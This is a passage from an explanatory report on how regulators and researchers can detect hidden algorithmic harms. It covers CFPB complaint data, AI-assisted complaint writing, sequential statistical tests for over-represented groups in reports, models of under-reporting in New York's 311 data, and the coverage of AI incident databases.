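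*The Hidden Costs of Financial Services*, a 2025 study using confidential CFPB data on nearly two million complaints, found little evidence that differences between firms systematically drive who gets paid. Customers with higher incomes and more education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund, allege fraud and attach documents, and firms responded more to them. The two studies cover different products, which may explain part of their disagreement. Either way, a payment is a poor measure of harm, and software trained to predict payments may partly learn to identify people who know how to ask for one.

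Wang and colleagues' review describes studies that tracked themes over time, sorted complaints by product or predicted companies' responses. None of these tasks involves finding an algorithm that complainants do not mention, and no published study appears to have discovered a hidden algorithmic harm from complaint text. Researchers could test this by taking a now-known harm, such as Michigan's false fraud accusations, and running software on complaints made before it was discovered. They would also have to count how often the software wrongly flagged other agencies.

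Errors in sorting complaints, especially false positives, can hide a pattern. In the lending example, if software missed 5% of refusal complaints at every lender, the ratio would stay at 3.3. If it also mislabelled 2% of all other complaints as refusals, the ratio would fall to about 2.4.

### When the wording changes the decision

Software that sorts complaints may also react to how people write. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested this with 1,000 complaints from the CFPB's database. AI models, instructed to preserve every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that varied the writer's apparent age, education, social status and location. Three AI systems then decided whether each version deserved money, another remedy or nothing.

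Styles that suggested an older, college-educated or higher-status writer did slightly better. The differences were small, and in the main test the chance of receiving money varied by no more than half a percentage point between groups. Changes to important facts, such as adding a documented bank error, had at least 49 times as much effect as the writer's style.

Individual decisions were less stable. When given two versions of the same complaint, the systems made different decisions about whether to award money in 2.6% to 6.3% of pairs. GPT-5-mini was the least consistent. For 23% of complaints, it awarded money for some of the 36 versions but not others. Some rewrites had accidentally changed a fact. Two other AI models checked a sample for this, and one flagged 3.3% of the rewrites and the other 11.7%. But inconsistent decisions were almost as common among the rewrites that neither model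 flagged. Putting every complaint into one plain style removed most of the education and status gaps in GPT-4o-mini's decisions, but did not make the decisions detectably more consistent.

Priest simulated decisions about remedies and did not test any regulator's own screening software, and newer models may be more consistent. Random inconsistency is a serious problem for a person seeking a refund, but it matters less to an official looking for patterns because it weakens a signal without pointing to the wrong company. Software that consistently gave less weight to one group's writing would be worse, because it could hide a harm to that group. Priest found little bias of this kind, but the 36 styles did not cover regional dialects or non-native English.

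### Over six million complaints a year

The CFPB runs the main US data set for this kind of analysis, but complaints have increased so fast that it is difficult to compare years. The bureau received 1.7 million complaints in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). In 2025, 88% concerned credit or consumer reports. All other products together drew about 830,000 complaints, of which only about 30,000 were about mortgages. One person can generate several complaints, because someone can name up to four companies in one session and the bureau sends a separate complaint to each, according to its *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025).

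Such growth can distort the proportional reporting ratio in either direction. Suppose companies that offer to repair credit records sent in another 1,000 credit-reporting complaints about the lender in the example. Its 40 complaints about refusals would then be among 1,400 complaints in total, and the ratio would fall from 3.3 to just under 1. If the companies instead sent in 50,000 such complaints about other lenders, the ratio would rise to 20. The lender would have treated its applicants the same way in both cases. Analysts can avoid this distortion by leaving credit-reporting complaints out of both groups.

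The bureau disagrees with consumer advocates about what the growth means. It attributes the increase to credit-repair companies, social media influencers who encourage followers to complain, and AI tools. In its annual report, the bureau accuses "bad actors" of using AI agents to flood the system with duplicate and spurious complaints. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, said the numbers reflect real mistakes in credit reports, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*.

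Both are probably partly right. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud, but one credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of these, so the figure may reflect that company's practices more than complainants' behaviour. AI also cannot explain the early growth, because complaints nearly tripled from 352,400 in 2019 to 994,000 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

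### Complaints written with AI

In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI had generated or substantially modified about 18% of the text in CFPB complaints by August 2024. The share had almost stopped rising by then, though this may be because newer AI text was harder to detect. It was higher in areas with fewer graduates (19.9%, compared with 17.4% elsewhere) and in highly urban areas (18.2%, compared with 10.9%). These figures don't show whether AI led anyone to complain who would otherwise have stayed silent.

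AI seems to help people who complain. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin analysed 1.1 million CFPB complaints from 2015 to 2024 and estimated that using AI raised the chance of a favourable outcome by 6.9 percentage points. Their statistical method was designed to separate the effect of AI from other differences between users and non-users. They also found that people who were otherwise less likely to succeed were more likely to use AI. If complaining becomes more worthwhile, some people who had seen no point in it may start, though data on who complains do not yet show this.

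Organisations in the UK and Ireland also link a rise in complaints to AI:

- **Housing:** Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, reports that complaints to the UK's Property Ombudsman were over 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. Greater awareness of consumer rights and housing reform also contributed, so AI's share of the increase is unclear.
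- **Data protection:** Ireland's regulator has asked people to "submit something short and to the point", according to Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*.
- **Politics:** Kommersant (2026), summarising an article in The Guardian, reports an estimate by a Labour Party correspondence officer that AI helps to write half of the emails the party receives. Researchers have named the problem "agentic flooding".

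AI may also change what people put in their complaints. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined lawsuits filed without a lawyer in US federal courts. When people did not use a standard form, complaints with signs of AI writing had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.0 before ChatGPT. On standard forms, complaints with signs of AI writing had slightly fewer citations than before. Legal citations do not help an official recognise a symptom. She needs details such as the date of the refusal and the lender's stated reason, which a form can ask for directly.

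Filters that reject similarly worded complaints can discard genuine ones. Credit bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site. If forty victims of the same fault ask ChatGPT for help, their letters may be similar, and a spam filter could remove the pattern that a disproportionality test is meant to find. Checking whether each complainant is a real customer would be safer than looking for repeated phrases.

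A chatbot might also tell someone who was refused a loan that lenders use scoring models, and she might then blame one in her complaint, though she would still be guessing. An increase in complaints that mention algorithms could therefore reflect the advice people receive rather than more harm.

### A harder form and no more published narratives

In February 2026, the CFPB added three pages of disclosures that people must click through before complaining, including a notice that they must first dispute credit report errors with the credit reporting agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026). In June, the CFPB announced further changes to its complaint portal, which now requires people who create an account to verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and gives companies clearer rules for classifying their responses.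 The bureau said it could not rely on complaint data to reflect the market unless it fixed the system's problems.

Identity checks should remove some fake complaints. But Grosz and Raval found that a simpler FTC form brought in up to 40% more complaints, so extra steps will probably deter some real victims too. If complaints about a company fall after the checks are added, analysts will have to work out whether the company or the new form caused the drop.

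On 14 August 2026, the CFPB stopped publishing complaint narratives, the accounts that people wrote in their own words and agreed to make public. It said that it cannot verify the narratives, that they are one-sided and unrepresentative, and that they do not always describe illegal conduct. It argued that publishing them could mislead consumers and needlessly harm companies' reputations. AFSA, a trade association for lenders, welcomed the decision in *The CFPB Addresses Database Flaw* (2026), arguing that one unverified narrative can affect a company for years.

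In *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*, Pluta (2026) rejected all of these reasons. Companies could publish a response beside each narrative, and the bureau published a narrative only after the company had confirmed that the writer was a customer. The bureau had never presented the database as a representative sample or a list of proven violations. Pluta also criticised the bureau for not consulting the public, which it had done before it began publishing narratives.

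Other critics stressed what the public would lose. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, writes that narratives helped the public and federal investigators spot problems, and that he used them repeatedly as a data reporter at ProPublica. Erie Meyer, the bureau's former chief technologist, called the database and its narratives "the earliest warning system we have" in a statement published by Protect Borrowers, an advocacy group. In NCLC's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database*, James Wylie of the National Fair Housing Alliance mentions people who were refused a mortgage and "couldn't get anyone to explain why", which is the symptom in the lending example.

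Complaints are unrepresentative, as the bureau says and Raval's fraud cases showed. But the counts by company and issue that the bureau still publishes come from the same complainants and have the same flaw. An investigator looking for a lead also does not need a representative sample, because she will check the company's records before drawing a conclusion.

The bureau still collects narratives and shares complaints with other agencies, so officials can search them for patterns. Outsiders can calculate ratios from the remaining fields and read old narratives in the bureau's online reading room, but they can no longer search new complaints for a symptom that has no category of its own. This matters because journalists, academics and campaigners, rather than regulators, found several of the hidden harms in the previous section. Priest also relied on narratives the bureau had published, and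 anyone repeating that experiment with new complaints may have to request the text under freedom of information law.

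## Can statistics correct for people who do not report?

The tests in the previous section compare companies with each other, but a regulator may also want to know whether a single lender's software harms some groups of applicants more than others. Underreporting is a bigger problem here, because groups differ in how readily they complain. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a test that works without a list of victims but relies on an assumption about how much reporting varies between groups. Researchers studying New York's 311 helpline have tried to replace that kind of assumption by estimating reporting rates from the reports themselves.

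### Comparing a group's share of reports with its size

In this invented example, 100,000 people apply for loans, and one in ten belongs to a particular group, such as women over 55.

| | The group | All applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongly refused | 850 (8.5%) | 5,000 (5%) |
| Reports | 85 | 500 |

The group makes up 10% of applicants but sends 17% of the reports, so it is over-represented by a factor of 1.7. Its relative risk is also 1.7, because the lender wrongly refuses 8.5% of its members and 5% of applicants overall. The two figures match because the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the probability of a report divided by the probability of harm, is the same for the group (85 / 850 = 0.1) as for all applicants (500 / 5,000 = 0.1).

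If the report-to-incidence ratios differ, over-representation and relative risk differ too. By Bayes' rule, a group's share of reports divided by its share of the population equals its members' chance of reporting divided by the average chance:

share of reports / share of population = P(report | group) / P(report)

The chance of a report is, by definition, the chance of harm multiplied by the report-to-incidence ratio. Substituting this above and below the line gives:

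over-representation = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio / population's report-to-incidence ratio)

A regulator can calculate the left-hand side from the reports and the make-up of the applicants. She wants to know the relative risk, but she cannot see the term in brackets, so Dai and colleagues ask her to assume an upper limit, b, for it. If a group is over-represented by a factor of at least β, and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the population's, its relative risk is at least β / b. In their example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the group experiences harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

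The report-to-incidence ratio also counts reports from people who suffered no harm, so it is not quite a reporting rate. If many applicants in one group complain after being fairly refused, the group's ratio goes up and the group becomes over-represented in the reports without any extra harm.

The same data can also give an absolute rate of harm if the regulator makes further assumptions about reporting rates. Suppose that unharmed members of a group report at the population's average rate and harmed members report at twice that rate. If the group's share of reports is 1.5 times its share of the population, then half its members must have been harmed. But the regulator cannot check the two assumed reporting rates from the reports alone.

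The test also requires the regulator to know what share of applicants belongs to each group, and each report must include the features that define the groups. US mortgage records contain this information for race, sex and age. An outsider is unlikely to know how many of an employer's applicants spent a year caring for a parent, and so could not test whether they were over-represented among the reports. The groups need not be demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest sorting patients by batch of medicine to find a badly made one. A regulator could sort loan applicants by the version of the scoring model that assessed them, if refusal letters included a code for it.

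The test is for databases that collect many people's reports about one system. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes this kind of reporting as a way to evaluate AI systems already in use. The test is not for catalogues of separate accidents, such as the AI Incident Database.

### Deciding when to raise the alarm

Reports arrive one at a time, and a regulator would like to act as soon as the evidence is strong enough. But if she repeats an ordinary significance test after every report, she will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually, because each test is another chance for one. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which account for this repeated checking.

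The simpler kind, a sequential Z-test, counts the group's reports and flags the group when the count exceeds what β allows by a safety margin. Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants and β is 1.2. After 1,000 reports in total, β allows 120 from the group. With the settings from the mortgage experiment below, the strict version of the test adds a margin of about 79, so it flags the group at 199 reports. A looser version adds about 51 and flags the group at 172. The looser version's guarantee against false alarms is only approximate and is less reliable when there are few reports, so the researchers required a minimum number of reports before that version could stop.

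The other kind works like a gamble. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and, before each report, stakes some of the money on the report coming from the group. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to profit if the group sends 12% of reports or fewer. A medium-sized stake would multiply the money by 1.44 when a report comes from the group and by 0.94 when it doesn't. If the group's share is exactly 12%, the gambler breaks even on average (0.12 × 1.44 + 0.88 × 0.94 = 1). If the share is 17%, the money tends to grow by about 1% per report. The test adjusts the stakes based on the reports so far and flags the group once the gambler has enough money.

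Testing many groups at once makes a false alarm more likely. Dai and colleagues therefore divide the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of groups, a method called a Bonferroni correction. With one group and an acceptable risk of 10%, the gambler has to reach $10. With 115 groups, the target for each is $1,150. A gambler without an advantage has at most a 1 in 1,150 chance of ever reaching that target, so the risk across all 115 groups is still at most 10%.

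At 1% growth per report, reaching $1,150 takes about 660 reports, compared with about 220 to reach $10. The correction therefore triples the number of reports needed in this example, though it made little difference when the researchers tried it on real vaccine reports. The size of the group matters more. With the same over-representation, a group making up 1% of applicants instead of 10% would need about 7,500 reports. This is a serious limitation for groups such as blind job applicants, who may be a small share of the people a system assesses.

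The guarantee also covers only the group's share of reports. A test can correctly find that a group is over-represented by more than β even if the cause is that its members complain more.

### Young men and COVID-19 vaccines

Dai and colleagues first tried the tests on real reports from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. This US government database combines voluntary reports from patients with compulsory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. Researchers had already established that COVID-19 vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in young men. Dai and colleagues checked how soon the tests would have detected this increased risk.

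The researchers went through the reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine in the order they arrived. They divided people by age and sex into 29 groups and estimated each group's share of the vaccinated population. They started with a β of 2, assuming that people without myocarditis in any group would report it at no more than twice the population's average reporting rate. If that is right, a group whose share of the reports is more than twice its share of the vaccinated population must include some real cases.

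Every test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The flag took 34 to 111 reports and would have come between 22 February and 20 April 2021, depending on the test and on whether β was 2, 2.5 or 3. The betting-style test needed 61 to 80 reports. Boys aged 12 to 17 came next, after 241 to 612 reports. US regulators did not authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May 2021.

The order of the reports could have made the tests look unusually quick or slow, so the researchers also shuffled the reports 100 times. With β set to 2, the looser Z-test flagged a group within 100 reports in all 100 shuffles. The betting-style test did so in about 80 shuffles, and the strict Z-test in about 20.

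Dai and colleagues conclude that such a test might have identified the problem with less data than researchers used. But vaccine reports are a favourable case, because people knew they had been vaccinated and myocarditis is a diagnosis that a doctor can write on a form. Dai and colleagues also knew which symptom to look for. They suggest that case studies published in early 2021 could have prompted an analyst to look at myocarditis, but the test could have raised an alarm on 22 February only if somebody had already been looking for it.

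An analyst who does not know which symptom to look for needs more reports, but not vastly more. Testing 1,000 symptoms for each of the 29 groups would have raised the gambler's target from $290 to $290,000. Because the money grows exponentially, reaching the higher target would take only about 2.2 times as many reports. A job applicant's difficulty arises before any report is made, because the applicant may not recognise the harm at all.

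### Refused mortgages

For mortgages, Dai and colleagues had to simulate the reports. They took the 2019 public records that The Markup had used to investigate racial gaps in lending, and kept about 183,000 refused applicants at three of the largest lenders. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. They divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age.

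This is a rough definition of harm, because a lender might refuse someone with few debts for a good reason, such as a history of missed payments. The Markup's *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (2021) reports that the government withholds applicants' credit scores from the public records, citing privacy. The experiment's "true" relative risks therefore measure how often each group met this definition, not how often lenders discriminated.

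The researchers simulated three patterns of reporting. In the first, applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to report a refusal (a probability of 0.9) and struggling applicants were the least likely (0.1). In the second, everyone reported. In the third, struggling applicants were the most likely to report (0.9) and those with healthy finances were the least likely (0.1). The table gives the average number of reports the betting-style test needed before it flagged any group, with that group's average true relative risk in brackets.

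| β | Healthy applicants report most | Everyone reports | Struggling applicants report most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The test found groups that had more harmful refusals, even when most reports came from people whose refusals did not count as harmful. Raising β made the test much slower. At a β of 1.8, with healthy applicants reporting most, one of 100 simulated runs had not flagged any group after 40,000 reports. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which does not invalidate the results.

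The looser Z-test needed far fewer reports, only 60 to 85 at a β of 1.2, but the groups it flagged had somewhat lower relative risks (1.50 to 1.62). When struggling applicants reported most and β was 1.6, the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of 1.05, so they were hardly worse off than anyone else. This result is hard to interpret, because the average was 1.47 at a β of 1.4 and 1.58 at 1.8, and the researchers do not explain the dip. The strict Z-test avoided such mistakes but needed 1,065 to 2,002 reports even at a β of 1.2.

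The simulated applicants were far more likely to report than real ones. Their chance of reporting was never below 10%, compared with Anderson's 4.8% for fraud victims, who at least knew about the fraud. The simulation also left out differences between groups in willingness to report. Two refused applicants with equally healthy finances had the same chance of reporting whatever their race, sex or age, so groups had different report-to-incidence ratios only because their members' finances differed. The highest ratio for any group was between 1.4 and 2.7 times the average, depending on the pattern, so the simulation tested what happens when some groups over-report, but not what happens when the most harmed group is reluctant to report at all.

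### Shared silence and unequal silence

In the first of two examples, everyone is equally unlikely to report. If only 0.5% of the 183,000 refused applicants reported, which is about what Anderson's rate would produce if one in ten of them recognised a harm, the regulator would receive about 915 reports in the year. Because everyone's chance of reporting has fallen by the same proportion, the mix of reports and the number the test needs stay the same. At a β of 1.2, the betting-style test needed 403 to 638 reports on average, so 915 would usually be enough. At 1.4 it needed 718 to 1,542, so it might or might not flag a group within the year.

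If only 0.05% reported, there would be about 92 reports a year. The test would need four to seven years at a β of 1.2, assuming the lenders kept treating people the same way. They could easily have replaced the software by then.

In the second illustration, the most harmed group is also the least likely to report harm. Suppose the group in the loan example still has a relative risk of 1.7, but its report-to-incidence ratio is only 0.39 times the average. It would send 33 of the 500 reports instead of 85. Its over-representation would be 1.7 × 0.39 = 0.66, so it would send fewer reports than expected for its size, and the test would not flag it. Collecting more reports would only make the regulator more certain that the group was under-represented.

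The figure of 0.39 is an extreme case because it comes from Raval's comparison of fraud complaints in all-Black zip codes and in zip codes with no Black residents, rather than a comparison of one group with the average. If the group instead reported at 0.39 times the rate of everyone outside it, its over-representation would be 0.74, still far too low for the test to flag at a β of 1.2. The test would flag the group if its report-to-incidence ratio were above 71% of the average (1.2 / 1.7). With the ratio at 0.39 times the average, the lender would have to harm the group's members more than three times as often as other people (1.2 / 0.39 = 3.1).

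The ceiling b limits how much a group can over-report, which helps a regulator avoid wrongly accusing a lender, but it allows a group to under-report by any amount. A flag is therefore some evidence of harm, but the absence of a flag is little evidence of safety. Detection takes longer when all groups under-report alike, and the harm can go completely undetected when under-reporting is concentrated in the harmed group.

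A regulator who knew how readily each group reported could correct for the differences, as Raval did using the FTC's lists of victims. Researchers studying 311 have tried to do this without such lists.

### Counting repeat reports of the same fallen tree

New Yorkers use 311 to tell the city about problems such as potholes and damaged trees. If one neighbourhood reports few damaged trees, its trees may be healthy or its residents may not bother to call. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses repeat reports to tell these apart. The first report shows that a damaged tree exists, and the speed at which other people report the same tree shows how readily people in that area report.

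In this invented example, the city hears about three damaged trees. It inspects them 10, 20 and 30 days after the first report, and in the meantime it receives two more reports about one tree, none about another and one about the last. The reporting rate is the number of further reports divided by the total time:

(2 + 0 + 1) / (10 + 20 + 30) = 0.05 reports a day

If people reported at the same rate before the first report as after it, the first report of a damaged tree would take an average of 20 days (1 / 0.05). The rate also gives the share of damaged trees that the city never hears about. If somebody clears a fallen tree after 30 days, there is a 22% chance that nobody will have reported it (e^(−0.05 × 30) = 0.22).

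Researchers can't start counting reports when the tree falls, because they don't know when that was. They also can't stop at the second report, because every tree would then have no further reports. Liu and colleagues proved that the calculation works if the count starts at the first report and the end date depends on people's reporting rate only through the reports received so far. They stopped counting when the city inspected or worked on the tree, or after 100 days, and they left out repeat calls by the same person.

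They applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020, allowing the reporting rate to vary with the type of problem and the neighbourhood. A hazardous tree in poor condition waited an average of 2.2 days for its first report in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage to roots, sewers or pavements, which is harder to see, the average wait was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents. Reports to two Chicago departments also showed large differences between neighbourhoods, though some of the demographic patterns differed.

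Areas with faster reporting had slightly fewer reported incidents per tree, so incident counts alone would have wrongly suggested that people there were less willing to report. The researchers also checked their estimates against storms, for which they knew roughly when the trees had fallen.

### Using neighbours to find unreported floods

Repeat reports cannot reveal an incident that nobody reports. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, tried to find such incidents using reports from neighbouring areas. If people in every surrounding area report a flood, an area with no reports has probably flooded too.

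Their model gives each census tract a hidden state, flooded or dry, which depends on its neighbours:

P(flooded) = 1 / (1 + exp[−2(θ₀ + θ₁ × (flooded neighbours − dry neighbours))])

Here θ₀ sets how common floods are overall and θ₁ sets how strongly neighbours resemble each other. For Hurricane Ida, which hit New York in September 2021, the researchers estimated θ₁ at 0.15. Changing one neighbour from dry to flooded therefore multiplies a tract's odds of flooding by about 1.8 (e^(4 × 0.15)).

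In the model, the probability that someone reports a flood in a flooded tract depends on characteristics such as the tract's population, income and racial make-up. The model assumes that no one reports a flood in a dry tract. It estimates flooding and reporting rates together, so if a certain kind of tract often has no reports while neighbouring tracts do, its estimated reporting rate falls.

A lack of reports is stronger evidence that nothing happened where people report more often. Suppose that, judging by neighbouring tracts, there is an 80% chance that a tract has flooded, but nobody there has reported anything. That chance falls to 29% if residents report 90% of floods, but only to 74% if they report 30%. In the second case, the city should probably send someone to look.

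Agostini and colleagues estimated that reporting rates were on average 24% higher for white New Yorkers than for Black New Yorkers, and 18% higher than for Hispanic New Yorkers. They also used the model to choose 100 tracts for inspection from those that had sent no reports. The residents of the chosen tracts were closer to the racial and educational mix of all the tracts without reports than when the tracts were chosen by a version of the model that assumed everyone reported at the same rate.

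But the model was not very accurate. In simulations where the researchers knew which tracts had flooded, it ranked a flooded tract with no reports above a dry one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the real hurricane, they had no record of which tracts flooded, so they used reports from roughly the first four hours to predict which tracts would report later. The model ranked these correctly 68% of the time, compared with 63% and 65% for two simpler methods. Allowing reporting rates to differ between neighbourhoods did not improve this figure, perhaps because later reports come from the same residents with the same habits.

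### Decisions that nobody else sees

Neither method transfers easily to job or loan applications. Many people can see and report the same fallen tree, but usually only the applicant sees a rejection email, so nobody else can report it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not easily handle" private incidents such as bed bugs in a flat, because the people who might report these probably talk to each other, while the method requires them to act independently.

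If a regulator treated the faulty software as the incident and each victim as a witness, two complaints about the same scoring model would count as repeat reports, but she would learn only how fast complaints about the model arrive. Ten complaints a month could mean that the model harms 1,000 people a month and 1% of them complain, or that it harms 100 and 10% complain. This ambiguity doesn't matter for a fallen tree, because there is one tree however many people walk past it, but the regulator wants to know the number of victims. She would also have to know which complaints concerned the same model. The method would work better for AI failures in public places, such as a driverless car blocking a junction.

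The flood model has a different problem, because it is unclear who counts as a neighbour when the harm comes from AI. Water spreads from one street to the next, but two people on the same street may apply to different lenders and have very different credit histories. A better equivalent would be two people who sent similar applications to the same software. If applicants with a gap in their CV complain about one employer, people with similar gaps who applied elsewhere through the same software may have suffered the same harm without complaining. But to find them, an analyst would need the applications and a record of which software each employer used. With that information, she could examine the decisions directly and would have little need for the complaints.

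The assumption that there are no false reports is also unrealistic for hiring. People can see whether a street is flooded, but rejected applicants can only guess whether the rejection was fair, and many who complain will be wrong.

Even if we knew which applicants were similar, the model would fail if none of them reported harm. It detects an unreported flood from reports nearby. If an advertising system hides a job from all women over fifty, the people most similar to each victim are also victims, and none of them knows it, so the model would wrongly infer that the group was unharmed.

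### Checking some decisions independently

Later work on 311 suggests that even limited independent checks can make complaints more informative. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined 9.6 million reports to 311, covering 139 types of problem, with about a million inspection results. The inspections covered only five types, including street conditions and rats, and inspectors rate each street only about once a year. The researchers left out inspections that followed a complaint, since these would have repeated the bias in the reports.

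Predictions based on both sources correlated 5.3 times as strongly with the real inspection results as predictions based on reports alone. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the correlation for reports alone must have been below 0.2. Balachandar and colleagues also cite Casey, Wilson and Yokum (2018), in which residents' reports of rats in Washington, D.C. did not accurately predict what inspectors found.

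For lending, the equivalent of a street inspection would be a review of a random sample of refusals. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people from each of two groups. Reviewers re-examine 500 refusals from each and find that 50 were wrong in group A and 25 in group B. This suggests about 1,000 wrongful refusals in group A, twice as many as the 500 in group B. If the regulator has received 20 valid complaints from group A and 25 from group B, the complaints alone make group B look slightly worse off, because only about 2% of group A's victims complained, compared with 5% of group B's.

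The review would reveal the disparity at this lender even if nobody had complained. Its results could also help the regulator interpret complaints about lenders whose files she has not reviewed. If another lender's applicants reported at the same rates, 20 valid complaints from each group would suggest about 1,000 victims in group A and 400 in group B. She would have to repeat the review at a few lenders to check whether reporting rates are similar.

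## Do existing AI incident databases contain these harms?

AI incident databases are open to everyone, and an entry doesn't need a complaint from a victim. But most entries start with a news article, so the press generally has to report a harm before a database includes it. Journalists and rejected applicants usually can't review a random sample of a lender's refusals, as a regulator can.

### Where the entries come from

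Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. Mengesha and colleagues report that the database had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit incidents they happen to read about, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to follow foreign news.

The OECD's monitor finds incidents in the news automatically. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD receives only the events tagged with an AI-related concept, such as machine learning or facial recognition, and analyses about 1,000 of them a day. Language models sort these into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly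 lead to an incident) and unrelated news.

A third database, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository, has a wider scope, so a debt scheme that simply averages people's incomes could qualify even if nobody would call it AI. Each entry has a summary and links to its sources. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes all three databases as collections of incidents reported in publicly available news media.

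In mid-2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Popchanovska and colleagues used 1,478 entries from a third database, AIAAIC. The databases overlap, and the OECD's contains many duplicates. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged records of the same event and removed OECD entries in which AI had not contributed to any actual harm. By September 2026, this left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 were only in the OECD's monitor.

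### A source has to blame AI first

There was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025 (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). The AI Incident Database's editors apply five tests (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). An incident must have a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, some harm or near miss beyond ordinary inconvenience, and at least one source that supports the essentials. To judge the causal link, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

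Editors don't need to know which model was involved, but the source has to establish that AI played a part. The imaginary job applicant could post about her rejection on LinkedIn and submit the post, because the guide allows first-hand social media posts when they are the only direct evidence. But she would be guessing that AI caused the rejection. The case of the man who blames a caseworker for his lost housing benefit is even less likely to be recorded. If a local newspaper ran his story without mentioning AI, Event Registry would not tag it as AI-related, and the OECD's language models would never process it.

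Hidden harms may also lack a specific event, since discrimination by software often appears only as a difference between groups. Under the guide, if a study reports a pattern but doesn't identify individual events, editors should file it as an "issue" rather than an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of such issues in the database's review queue, which built up because the definition of an incident was "eventy".

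The Markup's mortgage analysis might count only as an issue under these rules, and it would have difficulty meeting the causal test because it could not isolate the software's effect. But editors have discretion, and the guide includes a title template for systems that "denied, screened out, ranked, or flagged" a group of people. Hidden harms are therefore eligible in principle once someone has documented them well enough.

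### Which harms get in

Mengesha and colleagues think that incident databases are most likely to include sudden, dramatic harms, especially if AI is clearly to blame and the victims are vocal English speakers. They rank slow, diffuse harms to marginalised people as the least likely to be included, and place bias cases that end up in court and incidents that academics uncover in between.

In September 2026, the five latest entries on the AI Incident Database's welcome page concerned two American police officers who used licence-plate readers to track women, a man who allegedly made fake sexual images of a former neighbour, a knife attacker who had used ChatGPT to plan the attack, and medical transcription software that falsely recorded a patient as using psychedelic mushrooms. Four of the five had led to an arrest or a prosecution. According to a classification by MIT, systems that generate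 images, voices or video now account for around half of the database's reported incidents. People who find fake videos of themselves can see the harm, and they often guess correctly that AI made the videos.

The pattern is similar for children. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving minors: 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. About a third concerned sexualisation or sexual exploitation. Only three were classified as mainly causing discrimination across a population, among the wider harms the paper recorded. That number is probably too low, because the paper recorded only one wider harm per incident and put 147 incidents under human rights and civil liberties, some of which may also have involved discrimination. The paper warns that public reporting favours "acute, legally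 actionable, and media-legible events", and that harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot build up in private without producing anything to report.

A company could report a harm that victims and journalists miss, but this is rare. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the companies responsible. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not disclose it in its next filing. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%). These filings are meant for investors, so the figure does not show what companies would tell a regulator that asked.

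Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that the databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of the incidents they matched to filings, partly because so many people use these companies' products and partly because the study included only companies registered with the US securities regulator. A small lender that buys its scoring model from a vendor is much less likely to make the news.

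### Looking up the hidden harms

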